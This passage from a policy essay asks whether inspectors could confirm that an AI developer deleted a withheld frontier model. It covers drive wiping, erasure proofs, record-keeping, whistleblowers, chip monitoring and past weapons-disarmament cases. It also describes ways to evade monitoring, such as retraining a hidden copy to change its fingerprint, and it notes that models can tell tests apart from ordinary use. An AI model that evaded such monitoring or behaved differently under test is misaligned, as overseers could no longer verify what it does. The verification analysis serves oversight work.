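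The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using existing models but limits how much anyone can improve them. Any further training of a model that predates the treaty may use at most 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for training a new model. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the limit for new ones. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so nobody could stop people from running them.

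That reason doesn't apply to a withheld model, because only its developer has the weights. Even so, the training limits treat it like any other existing model, so the developer could apparently keep running it for anything except banned research. Scher and colleagues do cite a precedent for retroactive limits, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped dozens of existing ships, but they use it to justify a low limit on new training.

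Like Barnett's advice, their plan depends on stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous model. For new training runs above 10²² FLOP, the treaty's technical body could ask for checkpoints and the finished model. If the parties later agreed to delete such a model, they would have to delete the body's copies too.

Other proposals would pause work on a dangerous model without requiring its deletion. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends that governments pause development of any model that their AI safety institutes judge to be an unacceptable risk. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the developer isolates the dangerous model, protects it from theft and studies why it failed its tests. The developer then tries to make the model safer and resumes work once it meets a safety threshold. Deleting the model would defeat much of the purpose of this pause, although Alaga and Schuett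 accept that some models might be so dangerous that pausing isn't enough.

### What happens when someone leaves

An exchange also has to survive one side leaving. Finke surveyed the ending and withdrawal clauses of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None set criteria for ending the treaty entirely, and the clauses mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early. He recommends a five-year agreement on AI that the parties could extend by two years. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so the remaining parties should have time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts building one.

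That notice period could be too short for a party that has deleted its model. If rebuilding takes 150 days, the party would need about a month longer than the notice period, even if it began retraining on the first day. A rival with a hidden copy could use that copy as soon as it left the agreement. An agreement that included deletion might therefore need a longer notice period, or a rule that lets the remaining parties start rebuilding under inspection when another party announces that it is leaving.

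Scher and colleagues propose 12 months' notice and much stricter conditions. During that year, a departing country would have to show that it could no longer train or deploy dangerous AI. It would hand over or permanently disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. The withdrawal article doesn't mention model weights, although its wider category of assets that enable superintelligence might include them. A departing country could keep a copy of a withheld model and look for chips elsewhere.

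Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either permanently disable the other's chips. Or the two countries could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner left the treaty.

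### Custody instead of deletion

Under a similar arrangement for weights, the parties could place the files in custody in a third country and agree to release them if inspectors proved that someone had cheated. This would give the leader most of what it wants from keeping its model, including insurance and the option of deciding later. But its rival would have to trust the keeper not to steal the weights, hand them over under pressure or release them on a false accusation. If release required the rival's consent, a rival that cheated could block it. The weights would also have to be secure against the developer's own employees. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping weights at a few sites whose security another party can verify, including against insiders, but warns that protection from the most capable states could take many years to develop.

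Custody, like deletion, fails if a developer secretly keeps another copy of its model. The honest side is then better off under custody, because it can ask for its own model back when it discovers the cheating, whereas after deletion it would have to retrain. Deletion is better when the parties can't agree on a keeper or fear that the keeper would give in to the stronger party.

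## How far inspectors could establish that no copy remains

What a deletion is worth to a rival depends on what inspectors can confirm about it. A developer that says it has deleted a model could mean any of these things:

- This device no longer holds the model.
- Every copy that the developer has declared is gone.
- No copy exists anywhere.

A rival can rely fully on the deletion only if no copy exists anywhere. Inspectors can check a single device very thoroughly and can check declared copies about as well as the developer's records allow. But they have no direct test for undeclared copies, so they have to question people, gather intelligence and monitor what chips are running.

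### The size and number of copies

A withheld model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Compressing it to half a byte per weight would halve its size, and the compressed version might work almost as well.

Ordinary training leaves behind many copies of a model's weights. Groups of chips each hold the same weights while they work on different parts of the training text. Hardware often fails in a run that uses thousands of chips, so the software regularly saves checkpoints to avoid losing weeks of work. A checkpoint from which training can resume also records how each weight has recently been changing, which can make it several times as large as the weights alone. A hypothetical run that saved a 12-terabyte checkpoint every six hours for 150 days would produce 600 checkpoints totalling 7,200 terabytes, though a developer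 would probably delete most of them along the way.

More copies appear after pretraining ends. Each later stage of training produces its own checkpoints. Researchers copy the weights to other clusters for testing, every server that runs the model loads another copy, and storage systems automatically duplicate files in case a disk fails. Even an honest developer could easily lose track of a few copies.

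### Wiping a device

The US government's guide to wiping storage is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the latest revision in September 2025 to replace one from 2014. *Sanitisation* here means making it infeasible to get at the data with a given level of effort. NIST's draft of July 2025 describes three methods:

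- *Clear* overwrites every location that a user can reach, or resets the device. It protects against simple attempts to recover the data.
- *Purge* makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, but may leave the device usable.
- *Destroy* also makes recovery infeasible, and ruins the device, for example by melting it or burning it to ash.

Clearing a drive isn't enough for model weights, because the drive can hold data in places its user can't reach. NIST gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity, of which the user can reach only 900. Old data may survive in the other 124. An inspector could in principle read every physical block of the drive's memory chips. *Security of IoT Device* (2022), a paper on flash memory, describes this as the most reliable check but rejects it as too slow and expensive in practice.

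A much faster way to purge a drive is *cryptographic erase*. If the drive has encrypted everything it ever stored, its owner can make the data unreadable in a fraction of a second by destroying the encryption key. This is convenient for a company selling its old drives, but it would do little to reassure a rival, because the encrypted weights are still on the drive and anyone who kept the key can read them. A key is usually only a few dozen bytes long, so it is even easier to keep than the model. NIST advises against trusting this method when someone has backed up the key, unless the organisation is very confident about where the backups are.

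NIST's advice is meant for owners who want to stop strangers from recovering data they have discarded. Because such owners can generally trust their own staff, NIST thinks it is usually enough to check that the wiping tool finished without errors, and considers detailed sampling of the drive unnecessary unless the organisation requires it. In a pause, however, inspectors could not assume that the developer wants its data gone, so they would do better to watch it destroy the drives, which cost very little compared with a frontier model. They would need to choose the technique carefully, since NIST warns that shredding and pulverising suit only the least sensitive data, and that shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts of it readable.

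Inspectors also have to confirm that the drive held the model, because a developer could destroy a drive containing something else. Before the developer destroys the drive, inspectors could load the weights and test whether the model performs as the developer claimed. They could also record the file's *fingerprint*, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if any part of the file changes, and use it to recognise identical copies.

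### Filling a device with random data

Destroying every drive in a data centre would be wasteful if the developer could prove that they were empty. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed a way to do this for small devices such as sensors, which may contain malicious software that only pretends to delete itself. Their *proof of secure erasure* doesn't search for the old contents. It leaves no room for them:

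1. The inspector sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold.
2. The device writes this data over everything in its memory.
3. The device sends all of the data back.
4. The inspector checks that it matches the original.

Random data has no patterns, so the device can't compress it to make room for anything else. If the device keeps 16 bytes of its old contents, it has to discard 16 bytes of the random data, and its chance of guessing them correctly is 1 in 2¹²⁸. This depends on the size of the data, which the formal definition in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) requires to be as large as the device's entire writable memory.

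Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also describe a version in which the device returns only a short checksum. Calculating this checksum requires a key, which is the last part of the random data and at least 128 bits long. The device can't begin the calculation until it has received all the data, so it has to store the data first. With an ordinary checksum, the device could do the calculation as the data arrived and never store it.

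The inspector can save more time by checking a random sample of blocks. If a fraction *f* of the blocks is missing and the inspector checks *t* of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵗ

Suppose a data centre has 100 petabytes of storage, and inspectors send random data over 1,000 links at 10 gigabytes a second each. Filling the storage takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. Slow drives could take longer. A 20-terabyte hard disk that writes 250 megabytes a second needs about 22 hours to fill, although all the disks can fill at the same time.

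A 1-terabyte model would take up only 0.001 per cent of the storage, so *f* is 0.00001. Checking 300,000 random blocks would still give a 95 per cent chance of exposing a model left in place. With one-megabyte blocks, the sample is 300 gigabytes, which a single link can carry in 30 seconds. So the arithmetic doesn't rule out an erasure proof for a whole data centre, if the conditions hold.

The conditions are demanding. Perito and Tsudik assume that the inspector knows how much memory the device has, that nobody has modified its hardware, and that it gets no outside help. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) note in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that a device can easily defeat most such protocols by handing the work to another machine. Their own protocols detect outside help by timing the device's answers, and require only that communication with the other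 machine is relatively slow. In a data centre, inspectors would probably have to cut outside connections and fill all the storage at the same time, so that old data couldn't survive on a machine they hadn't reached yet.

Nobody seems to have tried this on anything so large. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first comparison of seven protocols on real hardware. It used three small devices, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory, and found the protocols feasible, though slow devices could take several seconds. In Perito and Tsudik's earlier test, sending random data to a sensor with 644 kilobytes took about a minute. A hundred petabytes is about 150 billion times as much data.

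Some protocols also guarantee the erasure of only part of the memory, in one case just one thirty-second. For protocols that allow slow outside communication, Gil-Pons and colleagues give an example that guarantees the erasure of 90 per cent of an 8-kilobyte memory. If inspectors could do no better in a data centre with 100 petabytes, the other 10 petabytes would have room for 10,000 copies of the model. These protocols aren't designed to prevent forensic recovery either, so cautious inspectors might still want to destroy the drives that had held the weights.

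Even a perfect erasure proof covers only the storage inspectors know about. The random data used to overwrite declared drives never reaches an undeclared drive, which could hold the whole model.

### Accounting for every declared copy

To confirm that all the declared copies are gone, inspectors need to know where the developer put them. NIST assumes that an organisation has already located its sensitive information, and warns that one that hasn't will probably lose control of some of that information. For each wiped device, NIST recommends a certificate listing the serial number, the wiping method and tool, the verification method, and the verifier's signature. If the organisation hasn't tracked its devices since they arrived, these certificates show only that the devices they cover are clean.

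A useful inventory would combine several kinds of record so that inspectors can look for disagreements between them. Purchase records and serial numbers list the drives that the developer owns, and training logs list when the software saved each checkpoint. Storage logs show where the files went, who copied them and when someone deleted them.

Suppose the training log lists 600 checkpoints, and the storage logs show that the developer deleted 580 and still has 15, leaving five unaccounted for. Those five may have been on a disk that failed, the software may have crashed before it finished saving them, or someone may have kept them. An honest developer might be unable to show which happened, much as Iraq struggled to account for weapons it had destroyed without proper records. Good records therefore protect honest developers as well as their rivals.

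A developer that rents its computers has to include the cloud company in the inventory. NIST says cloud customers typically have no direct access to the physical drives, so cryptographic erase may be their only option. Inspectors would need the cloud company to show where it had stored and copied the files, and they might need another government's permission to visit the site.

A developer could also falsify its records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests using a cryptographically signed ledger to make records of a company's software code easier to audit later, and the same idea could apply to checkpoints. In one common design, each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, so changing an old entry also changes the fingerprints in all later ones. If inspectors regularly copy the latest fingerprint, they can detect changes to earlier entries.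 But the developer could have left a copy of the model out of the ledger from the beginning.

Scher considers recordkeeping easier to introduce than full-time auditors inside the company, but weaker as evidence. He also suggests having at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is going on, which he thinks would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent cheat. A similar statement could cover copies of the weights.

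*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a stronger check called *compute accounting*. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, and inspectors repeat some of the work to see whether the register is accurate. For a withheld model, inspectors could start from one checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. A match would be good evidence that both files came from the run in the log. Inspectors would have to do this before the deletion, in a data centre that both sides trusted, and few if any such data centres exist. They would also make another copy of the weights, which someone would then have to delete.

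### Watching the weights from the start

Inspectors would have a much easier job if their monitoring had begun before the model was trained. If the developer trained it at a single sealed site and no weights ever left, destroying all the storage there would destroy every copy. Inspectors could then be fairly confident that no copy remained, without having to search elsewhere.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a limit on how fast data can flow between a group of chips and the outside. The limit is mainly meant to stop distant sites from training a model together, but it would also make it slower to copy the weights out. At 10 gigabytes a second, someone could copy out a 1-terabyte model in under two minutes. At 1 megabyte a second, it would take 11.6 days, while the connection could still carry text to several thousand users. The limit could probably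 work with minor changes to existing technology. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying drives out of the building.

As far as is publicly known, no company had an arrangement like this for the models it was withholding in late 2026. Inspectors who arrived later could seal the data centres and watch the remaining copies, but they couldn't rule out Barnett's main worry, that a copy was already elsewhere. A developer that expects to join a pause could make deletion easier to verify by keeping its next model at one site and inviting outsiders to watch from the first day of training. The main drawback would be inconvenience for its own researchers, who would have to work within the same restrictions.

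### Asking people

Without a complete history of the weights, inspectors have to look for indirect signs of a hidden copy. Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments verify limits on AI research. Several could also help reveal a copy or the people using it, though he wasn't writing about deletion.

Whistleblowers are among the most promising ways to detect a hidden copy. Scher recommends secure and anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He models the rewards on a programme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A state that hid a model might never pay a fine, so the other parties to the agreement would probably have to fund the rewards.

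Inspectors can also interview the people who worked on the model. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. To check a deletion, inspectors could start with the people listed in the access logs, ask them about particular events, such as who moved a certain checkpoint and why, and compare their answers with each other and with the logs. Specific questions like these are probably more useful than asking whether anyone is hiding a model, because a liar would have to invent details that fit the records.

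Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An employee who knew this government was hiding a copy would then have to say so in front of its officials. The parties could allow private interviews instead, but a government might reasonably worry that foreign inspectors would use them to learn about training methods or recruit spies.

Lie detectors are less promising. The CIA and the NSA require polygraph tests for all their staff, but Scher notes that scientists haven't established that the tests are reliable for screening. He thinks even weak signals could prompt a closer look. That seems reasonable if inspectors treat a failed test only as a reason to check further. Otherwise, an agreement that everyone is keeping could collapse because a few nervous engineers failed the test.

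Intelligence agencies could intercept communications, recruit informants, and look for suspicious hiring or payments for chips. Scher thinks that AI research would be harder for them to find than past weapons programmes, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres. Storing a copy of a model requires neither. If an agency learned where a copy might be, inspectors would need the right to go there quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member country, which the country has no right to refuse, but no country has used this power.

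Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find secret projects. Neither is likely to find a copy that one or two people keep in a safe.

### Watching what chips run

Inference monitoring is meant to catch the use of a hidden copy. In outline, it works like this:

1. Governments or companies declare their AI chips. Inspectors count them and use cameras or other checks to make sure that the chips stay where they are.
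2. Monitoring software or hardware records what the chips are doing.
3. Automated classifiers compare these records with what the agreement allows.
4. Inspectors investigate anything that doesn't fit.

The classifiers could examine the content of the work, including users' requests, the model's answers and its use of other software. Many AI companies already do this to detect misuse. Scher thinks they could easily extend it to forbidden AI research, but that it would be very hard to prove to outsiders that the monitoring covered everything. Users or models might also disguise what they were doing.

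Content alone may not show which model produced it, since a withheld model's answer to an ordinary question can look much like a permitted model's. An agreement that forbade any use of the withheld model would therefore need to check which models the chips had loaded. It could use a list of forbidden models, but a developer could train its hidden copy a little further, and the fingerprint would no longer match. Chips could instead refuse to run anything not on a list of approved models. Scher favours this approach for a different reason, which is that testers can't reliably rule out dangerous abilities in an unknown model. The closest precedent is the software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which Scher says has a poor record.

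*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes hardware that could make such checks harder to evade. A secure processor next to each AI chip would take snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the chip's owner had declared. A protective case could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. The paper estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

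All of these methods depend on knowing where the chips are. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100s and inspectors monitor 99 per cent of them. The remaining 100,000 could run more than 3,000 copies of a model that needs 32 chips. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge, and thinks monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all relevant clusters.

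Still, monitoring only the large clusters could make a hidden copy much less useful. Scher expects that rule-breakers in small secret data centres would want to move their work to larger monitored ones, since most of the computing power is there. If those clusters run only approved models, a developer with a hidden copy could use it on a few secret chips, but couldn't load it across its ordinary data centres without first disabling the monitoring or expelling the inspectors. Either would warn its rivals. They might get less warning than from a 150-day training run, but more than if the developer could quietly switch the model on.

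Inspectors might also detect a hidden model through its effect on permitted ones. If a developer's public models improved faster than its declared research could explain, the developer might be using the hidden model to write their code or training data. Scher suggests that outside evaluators look for such gains. The evaluators couldn't treat the gains as proof, because nobody can predict very well how much a given change in training will improve a model, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use.

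Most of these technical checks aren't ready. Scher says governments could easily introduce whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence gathering and signed statements, while checks on what chips are running need significant research first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that most of the methods it covered needed years of development, but noted that physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology. If a pause began soon, a rival would have to rely mostly on human sources and on inspectors inside the known data centres.

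### Why keeping a model is easier to prove

A developer can prove that it still has a model with a *proof of retrievability*. It divides the file into blocks and registers a fingerprint of the whole file. Later, a checker picks some blocks at random, and the developer must return a short answer that it could calculate only if it still had those blocks. If 1 per cent of the file is missing, a test of 300 random blocks has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap. The developer doesn't have to hand over the file and can repeat the proof every month.

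An auditor verifying that a developer has kept a model must first confirm that the registered file is really the model. Otherwise, the developer could keep proving that it had retained a worthless file. Inspectors need to make the same check before a deletion. After that, deletion is harder to prove than retention, because inspectors have to rule out copies everywhere one might be, rather than confirm that a single copy survives.

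Failing a proof of retrievability doesn't prove deletion either, because a developer that still has the file can choose not to answer. Perito and Tsudik call the resemblance between their problem and proofs of retrievability superficial, because their device must also show that it "stores nothing else". This is possible because the device has a small, fixed memory that the inspector can fill, whereas a company can add storage by buying another drive.

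This difference helps with custody, because both sides can regularly confirm that the keeper still has the weights, although they can't rule out a hidden second copy.

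## What the destruction of weapons shows about reassurance

No AI developer is publicly known to have deleted a frontier model to reassure a rival. The closest evidence comes from states that gave up weapons and then had to convince other states that the weapons were gone. Four cases are well documented, and they differ mainly in who watched the destruction and what the state kept.

### Iraq: destruction without witnesses

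After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq was supposed to declare what it had, and a new inspection body, UNSCOM, would oversee the destruction. According to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), UNSCOM could go anywhere without notice, copy any record, interview staff and photograph the country from the air. Inspectors of an AI company would be very unlikely to get such broad powers.

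UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of the weapons that Iraq declared, but Iraq hid many others. It declared 48 operational missiles but kept back another 85, and it declared none of its biological weapons, according to an account of the inspections published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, and it told UNSCOM only the following March. Iraqi teams blew up missiles and warheads and buried them in the desert. Iraq later told the Security Council that it had made no written or visual record of the destruction, "as it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody".

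UNSCOM then tried to reconstruct what had happened. Iraq claimed, for example, that 15 special missile warheads had arrived at a site called Nibai on 8 July 1991 and that its teams had destroyed them there the next day. UNSCOM's aerial photograph of Nibai from that day showed no warheads and no destruction. Iraq also said it had destroyed some missile launchers in July. After photographs contradicted this too, it changed the date to October, having coached its staff for six years to support the first version. The launchers may well have been gone, but Iraq had lied about how it got rid of them, which gave inspectors good reason to doubt everything else it said.

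At first, UNSCOM generally took Iraq's declarations at face value and later had to revise its positive conclusions as a result, according to its January 1999 report to the United Nations. The turning point came in 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the manager of his weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Inspectors then increasingly expected Iraq to prove that it had nothing left. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes such proof as very difficult for any country and often impossible.

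The inspectors left in December 1998, and their successors, UNMOVIC, began work in Iraq only in November 2002. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991, but Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Security Council that Iraq had no convincing evidence of the destruction. He also reported that an Iraqi air force document recorded the use of 13,000 chemical bombs in the war with Iran, whereas Iraq had declared 19,500. That left 6,500 bombs, with about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, unaccounted for. Blix was careful not to claim that these weapons still existed.

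By February 2003 UNMOVIC had made more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and found only a few empty chemical munitions (UN News, *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq*, 2003). The United States and its allies invaded the following month.

The Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team of about 1,750 people, then visited 1,200 suspected sites. Its leader, Charles Duelfer, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 2004 that the group had found no stockpiles (*The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence*, 2005). Iraq had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, so its central claim about them had been true. Duelfer still couldn't say for certain whether weapons material had left the country before the war, and he couldn't rule out hidden stocks, although he judged that there were none.

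By then investigators could question Saddam, search his ministries and go wherever they liked. But Duelfer explains in *Finding the Truth* that Saddam's government often didn't write down its most sensitive decisions. If an occupying army couldn't fully establish what had happened to tonnes of chemicals, inspectors visiting an AI company are unlikely to establish what happened to every copy of a file.

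But better records might not have prevented the war. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders had no good option, because disclosing more made other states less likely to lift sanctions, and continued denial didn't get the sanctions lifted either. Saddam may also have wanted some doubt to remain. Senator John Warner, summarising the Survey Group's findings at the hearing, said that Saddam had used the ambiguity to deter his neighbours. Scholars also disagree about how much the weapons mattered to Washington. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) distinguishes a "security school", which attributes the invasion to fear of the weapons and of terrorism, from a "hegemony school", which attributes it to a desire to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, even perfect proof that Iraq had destroyed its weapons might have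 made little difference, much as deleting a model makes little difference to a rival that acts for gain.

Proof that Iraq had destroyed its weapons would also not have shown what it might do next. Duelfer estimated that by 2003 Iraq could have produced mustard gas within months and nerve agents within two years, and most senior officials expected the programmes to restart once sanctions ended. Similarly, a developer that deletes its model keeps the people and equipment it needs to make another.

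The inspectors apparently found it easier to stop Iraq from rebuilding its weapons than to establish what it had done with the old ones. UNMOVIC writes that some secret missile projects stopped when long-term monitoring began, and that banned missile work resumed only between 1999 and 2002, when there were no inspectors in Iraq. UNMOVIC was judging its own record and its predecessor's, but Kamel and other senior Iraqis also said that the inspections had deterred them.

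### South Africa: counting the uranium afterwards

Like Iraq in the summer of 1991, South Africa destroyed weapons without outside witnesses, yet other states largely believed it. In February 1990 its president ordered the dismantling of the country's six completed nuclear weapons and a partly built seventh. By 6 September 1991 technicians had removed and melted down all the highly enriched uranium. Ten days later South Africa's inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into force, but the government didn't reveal that it had built the bombs until March 1993 (dates from *South Africa reveals it had six nuclear weapons until 1990*, in *Arms Control Today*). IAEA inspectors therefore spent more than a year checking the uranium before South Africa told them it had been for weapons.

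Their main tool was a *material balance*. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb. An enrichment plant separates uranium into a small amount rich in uranium-235 and a large amount of depleted uranium, which has little uranium-235 left. The plant doesn't create or destroy uranium-235, so whatever goes in must end up in the product, the depleted uranium or losses along the way. Suppose a country declares 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (the quantities in this example are invented).

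| | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Fed into the plant | 100,000 | 711 |
| Declared enriched uranium | 400 | 360 |
| Depleted uranium left over | 99,500 | 261 |
| Missing | 100 | 90 |

The missing 100 kilograms are 90 per cent uranium-235, like the declared product, so inspectors should suspect that the country has hidden a fifth of what it made. They can weigh and test the depleted uranium themselves, which makes it harder for the country to falsify its records without being caught.

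At first the figures for South Africa's two enrichment plants didn't add up. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes four further visits, in which a team examined thousands of operating records from the pilot plant, which had made the weapons material. The records covered shutdowns as well as production, and technical reports described chemical losses peculiar to the plant's design. The apparent gap shrank considerably, and the team concluded that the balance was reasonable given the normal uncertainties. It also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made and found this consistent with South Africa's declaration. The team postponed work on a discrepancy at the second plant, which made uranium unsuitable for weapons.

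This was partly luck. According to a speaker in a talk published by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the check was possible only because South Africans had broken the rules by keeping 15 years of plant records. The weapons records were much worse. South Africa had destroyed most of the classified documents by the day before the announcement, the lists of dismantled parts were short and handwritten, and nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first device. The IAEA could accept these gaps because a bomb is useless without enriched uranium, and the agency had a good account of the uranium.

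The IAEA team wanted South Africa to damage the remaining sensitive parts so badly that restoring one would be no faster or cheaper than designing or building it again. This definition of destruction would also work well for AI models. A developer that kept a late checkpoint, for example, would not meet it.

South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons but kept their uranium, the hardest ingredient to make. It melted the uranium, some hundreds of kilograms, into ingots that IAEA inspectors checked regularly. This arrangement was closer to custody than to deletion. The ingots also helped persuade others that South Africa had disarmed, because inspectors could weigh them.

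South African History Online reports that the IAEA confirmed in August 1994 that South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons, but that some researchers still doubt whether the country disclosed all the enriched uranium it had made. Secrecy before 1993 had already led the African National Congress to accuse the government of hiding weapons material. The case is good evidence that a state can prove something about past destruction. It gives little support to the idea that such proof changes what a rival does, because no nuclear-armed rival was waiting for proof that South Africa had disarmed before deciding whether to do the same.

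South Africa's motives also mattered. Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had chosen to disarm and welcomed inspectors to create confidence. If a government forces a developer to delete its model, the developer may behave more like Iraq and give inspectors only what they ask for.

### The 1987 missile treaty: destruction in front of the rival

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2017). By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States, 1,846 compared with 846 (Atomic Archive, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*).

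The process worked roughly like this:

1. Each side declared its missiles and where they were. The Soviet list included 654 SS-20s, which could reach most of Europe.
2. Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect in June 1988, each side's inspectors went to the other's sites to count the missiles.
3. Each side then destroyed its missiles while the other's inspectors watched. As the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* describes, most were either exploded unarmed, with their stages burned, or cut in half and stripped of their wings and tails.
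4. From July 1988 up to 30 inspectors from each side lived outside a former missile plant in the other country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked the vehicles that came out.

A history published by the Federation of American Scientists records 129 American inspection teams and 64 escort teams at the eliminations in the first three years. Each side therefore saw what happened to the missiles on the other's list, whereas no outsider had watched Iraq secretly destroy weapons in 1991 or South Africa dismantle its bombs.

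Inspectors couldn't be certain that the lists were complete. But a secret stock of missiles would have needed launchers and trained crews, and neither side could test a missile in flight without the other noticing. A few hidden missiles wouldn't have changed much, because both countries still had thousands of other nuclear weapons. The treaty also let both countries remove the nuclear devices and guidance systems before destroying a missile. Since neither side gave up its protection against the other cheating, supporters of keeping a withheld model can cite this treaty as easily as supporters of deletion can.

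Both sides did what they had promised, and later arms treaties copied the inspections. Some of the inspectors came to trust one another. A former American site commander at Votkinsk told The Moscow Times (2012) that he still respected the Soviet officers he had worked with. But it is hard to say how much the treaty improved relations, because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was already trying to end the Cold War when he signed it.

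The treaty's inspections ended on 1 June 2001, after 13 years, but its ban on making, testing and possessing the missiles continued, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* reports that the United States complained of Russian violations from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019. Russia denied breaking the treaty. In August 2025 it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its self-declared moratorium on deploying such missiles.

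The dispute was about a new Russian missile, not old ones hidden from inspectors. The destruction had succeeded, but it couldn't prevent a later government from building a replacement. By the time the United States complained, INF inspectors had been gone from Russia for more than a decade. Nobody can know whether they would have caught or deterred a violation. A pause that relied on deletion would have the same weakness if monitoring ended before the pause did.

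### Libya: giving up something that others want

Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American and British teams helped remove the nuclear equipment, and international inspectors checked what remained. The United States responded by lifting most of its sanctions in 2004 and restoring full diplomatic relations in 2006.

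UNMOVIC contrasted Libya with Iraq, noting that Libya had admitted its past programmes, that inspections had gone smoothly and that others had accepted its declarations. Libya's openness had persuaded other states that it had declared everything, but Gaddafi had concealed chemical weapons. The new government declared them after he fell, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed their existence in early 2012.

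In 2011 Libyans rose up against Gaddafi, and NATO countries bombed his forces. Rebels overthrew and killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry said in March, soon after the bombing began, that the United States had used promises of security and better relations to persuade Libya to disarm, and had then attacked it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also criticised Gaddafi that month for handing over his nuclear equipment. On this reading, a government that gives up its most powerful weapon depends on the goodwill of its enemies.

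There are good objections to this argument. Libya had no nuclear weapon to give up and was probably years away from having one. The intervention came more than seven years after Libya agreed to disarm, and it followed an uprising that had nothing to do with that decision. Libya's experience can't explain why North Korea wanted nuclear weapons, since North Korea had already tested them in 2006 and 2009. Its government also had an obvious interest in finding reasons not to disarm.

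These objections don't fully answer the North Korean argument, which depends on what would have happened if Gaddafi had kept his programme. If he had obtained a bomb by 2011, NATO might have been much more reluctant to intervene. If the programme had failed, as it easily could have, keeping it would only have prolonged the sanctions.

Deletion is risky for a developer because it binds only the party that deletes, and a rival that sincerely promised to keep the pause may later get new leaders or change its mind. Most states that disarm don't end up like Libya, but governments that still have weapons may remember Libya better than the other states that disarmed. Similarly, if the first developer to delete a model lost badly afterwards, others would probably be slow to follow, whatever the reason.

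### Nothing to weigh

AI models are harder to count than weapons. A country can't make highly enriched uranium without using up natural uranium, and it can't make a second missile out of the first. But a developer can copy a model's weights without using up anything that inspectors could later find missing.

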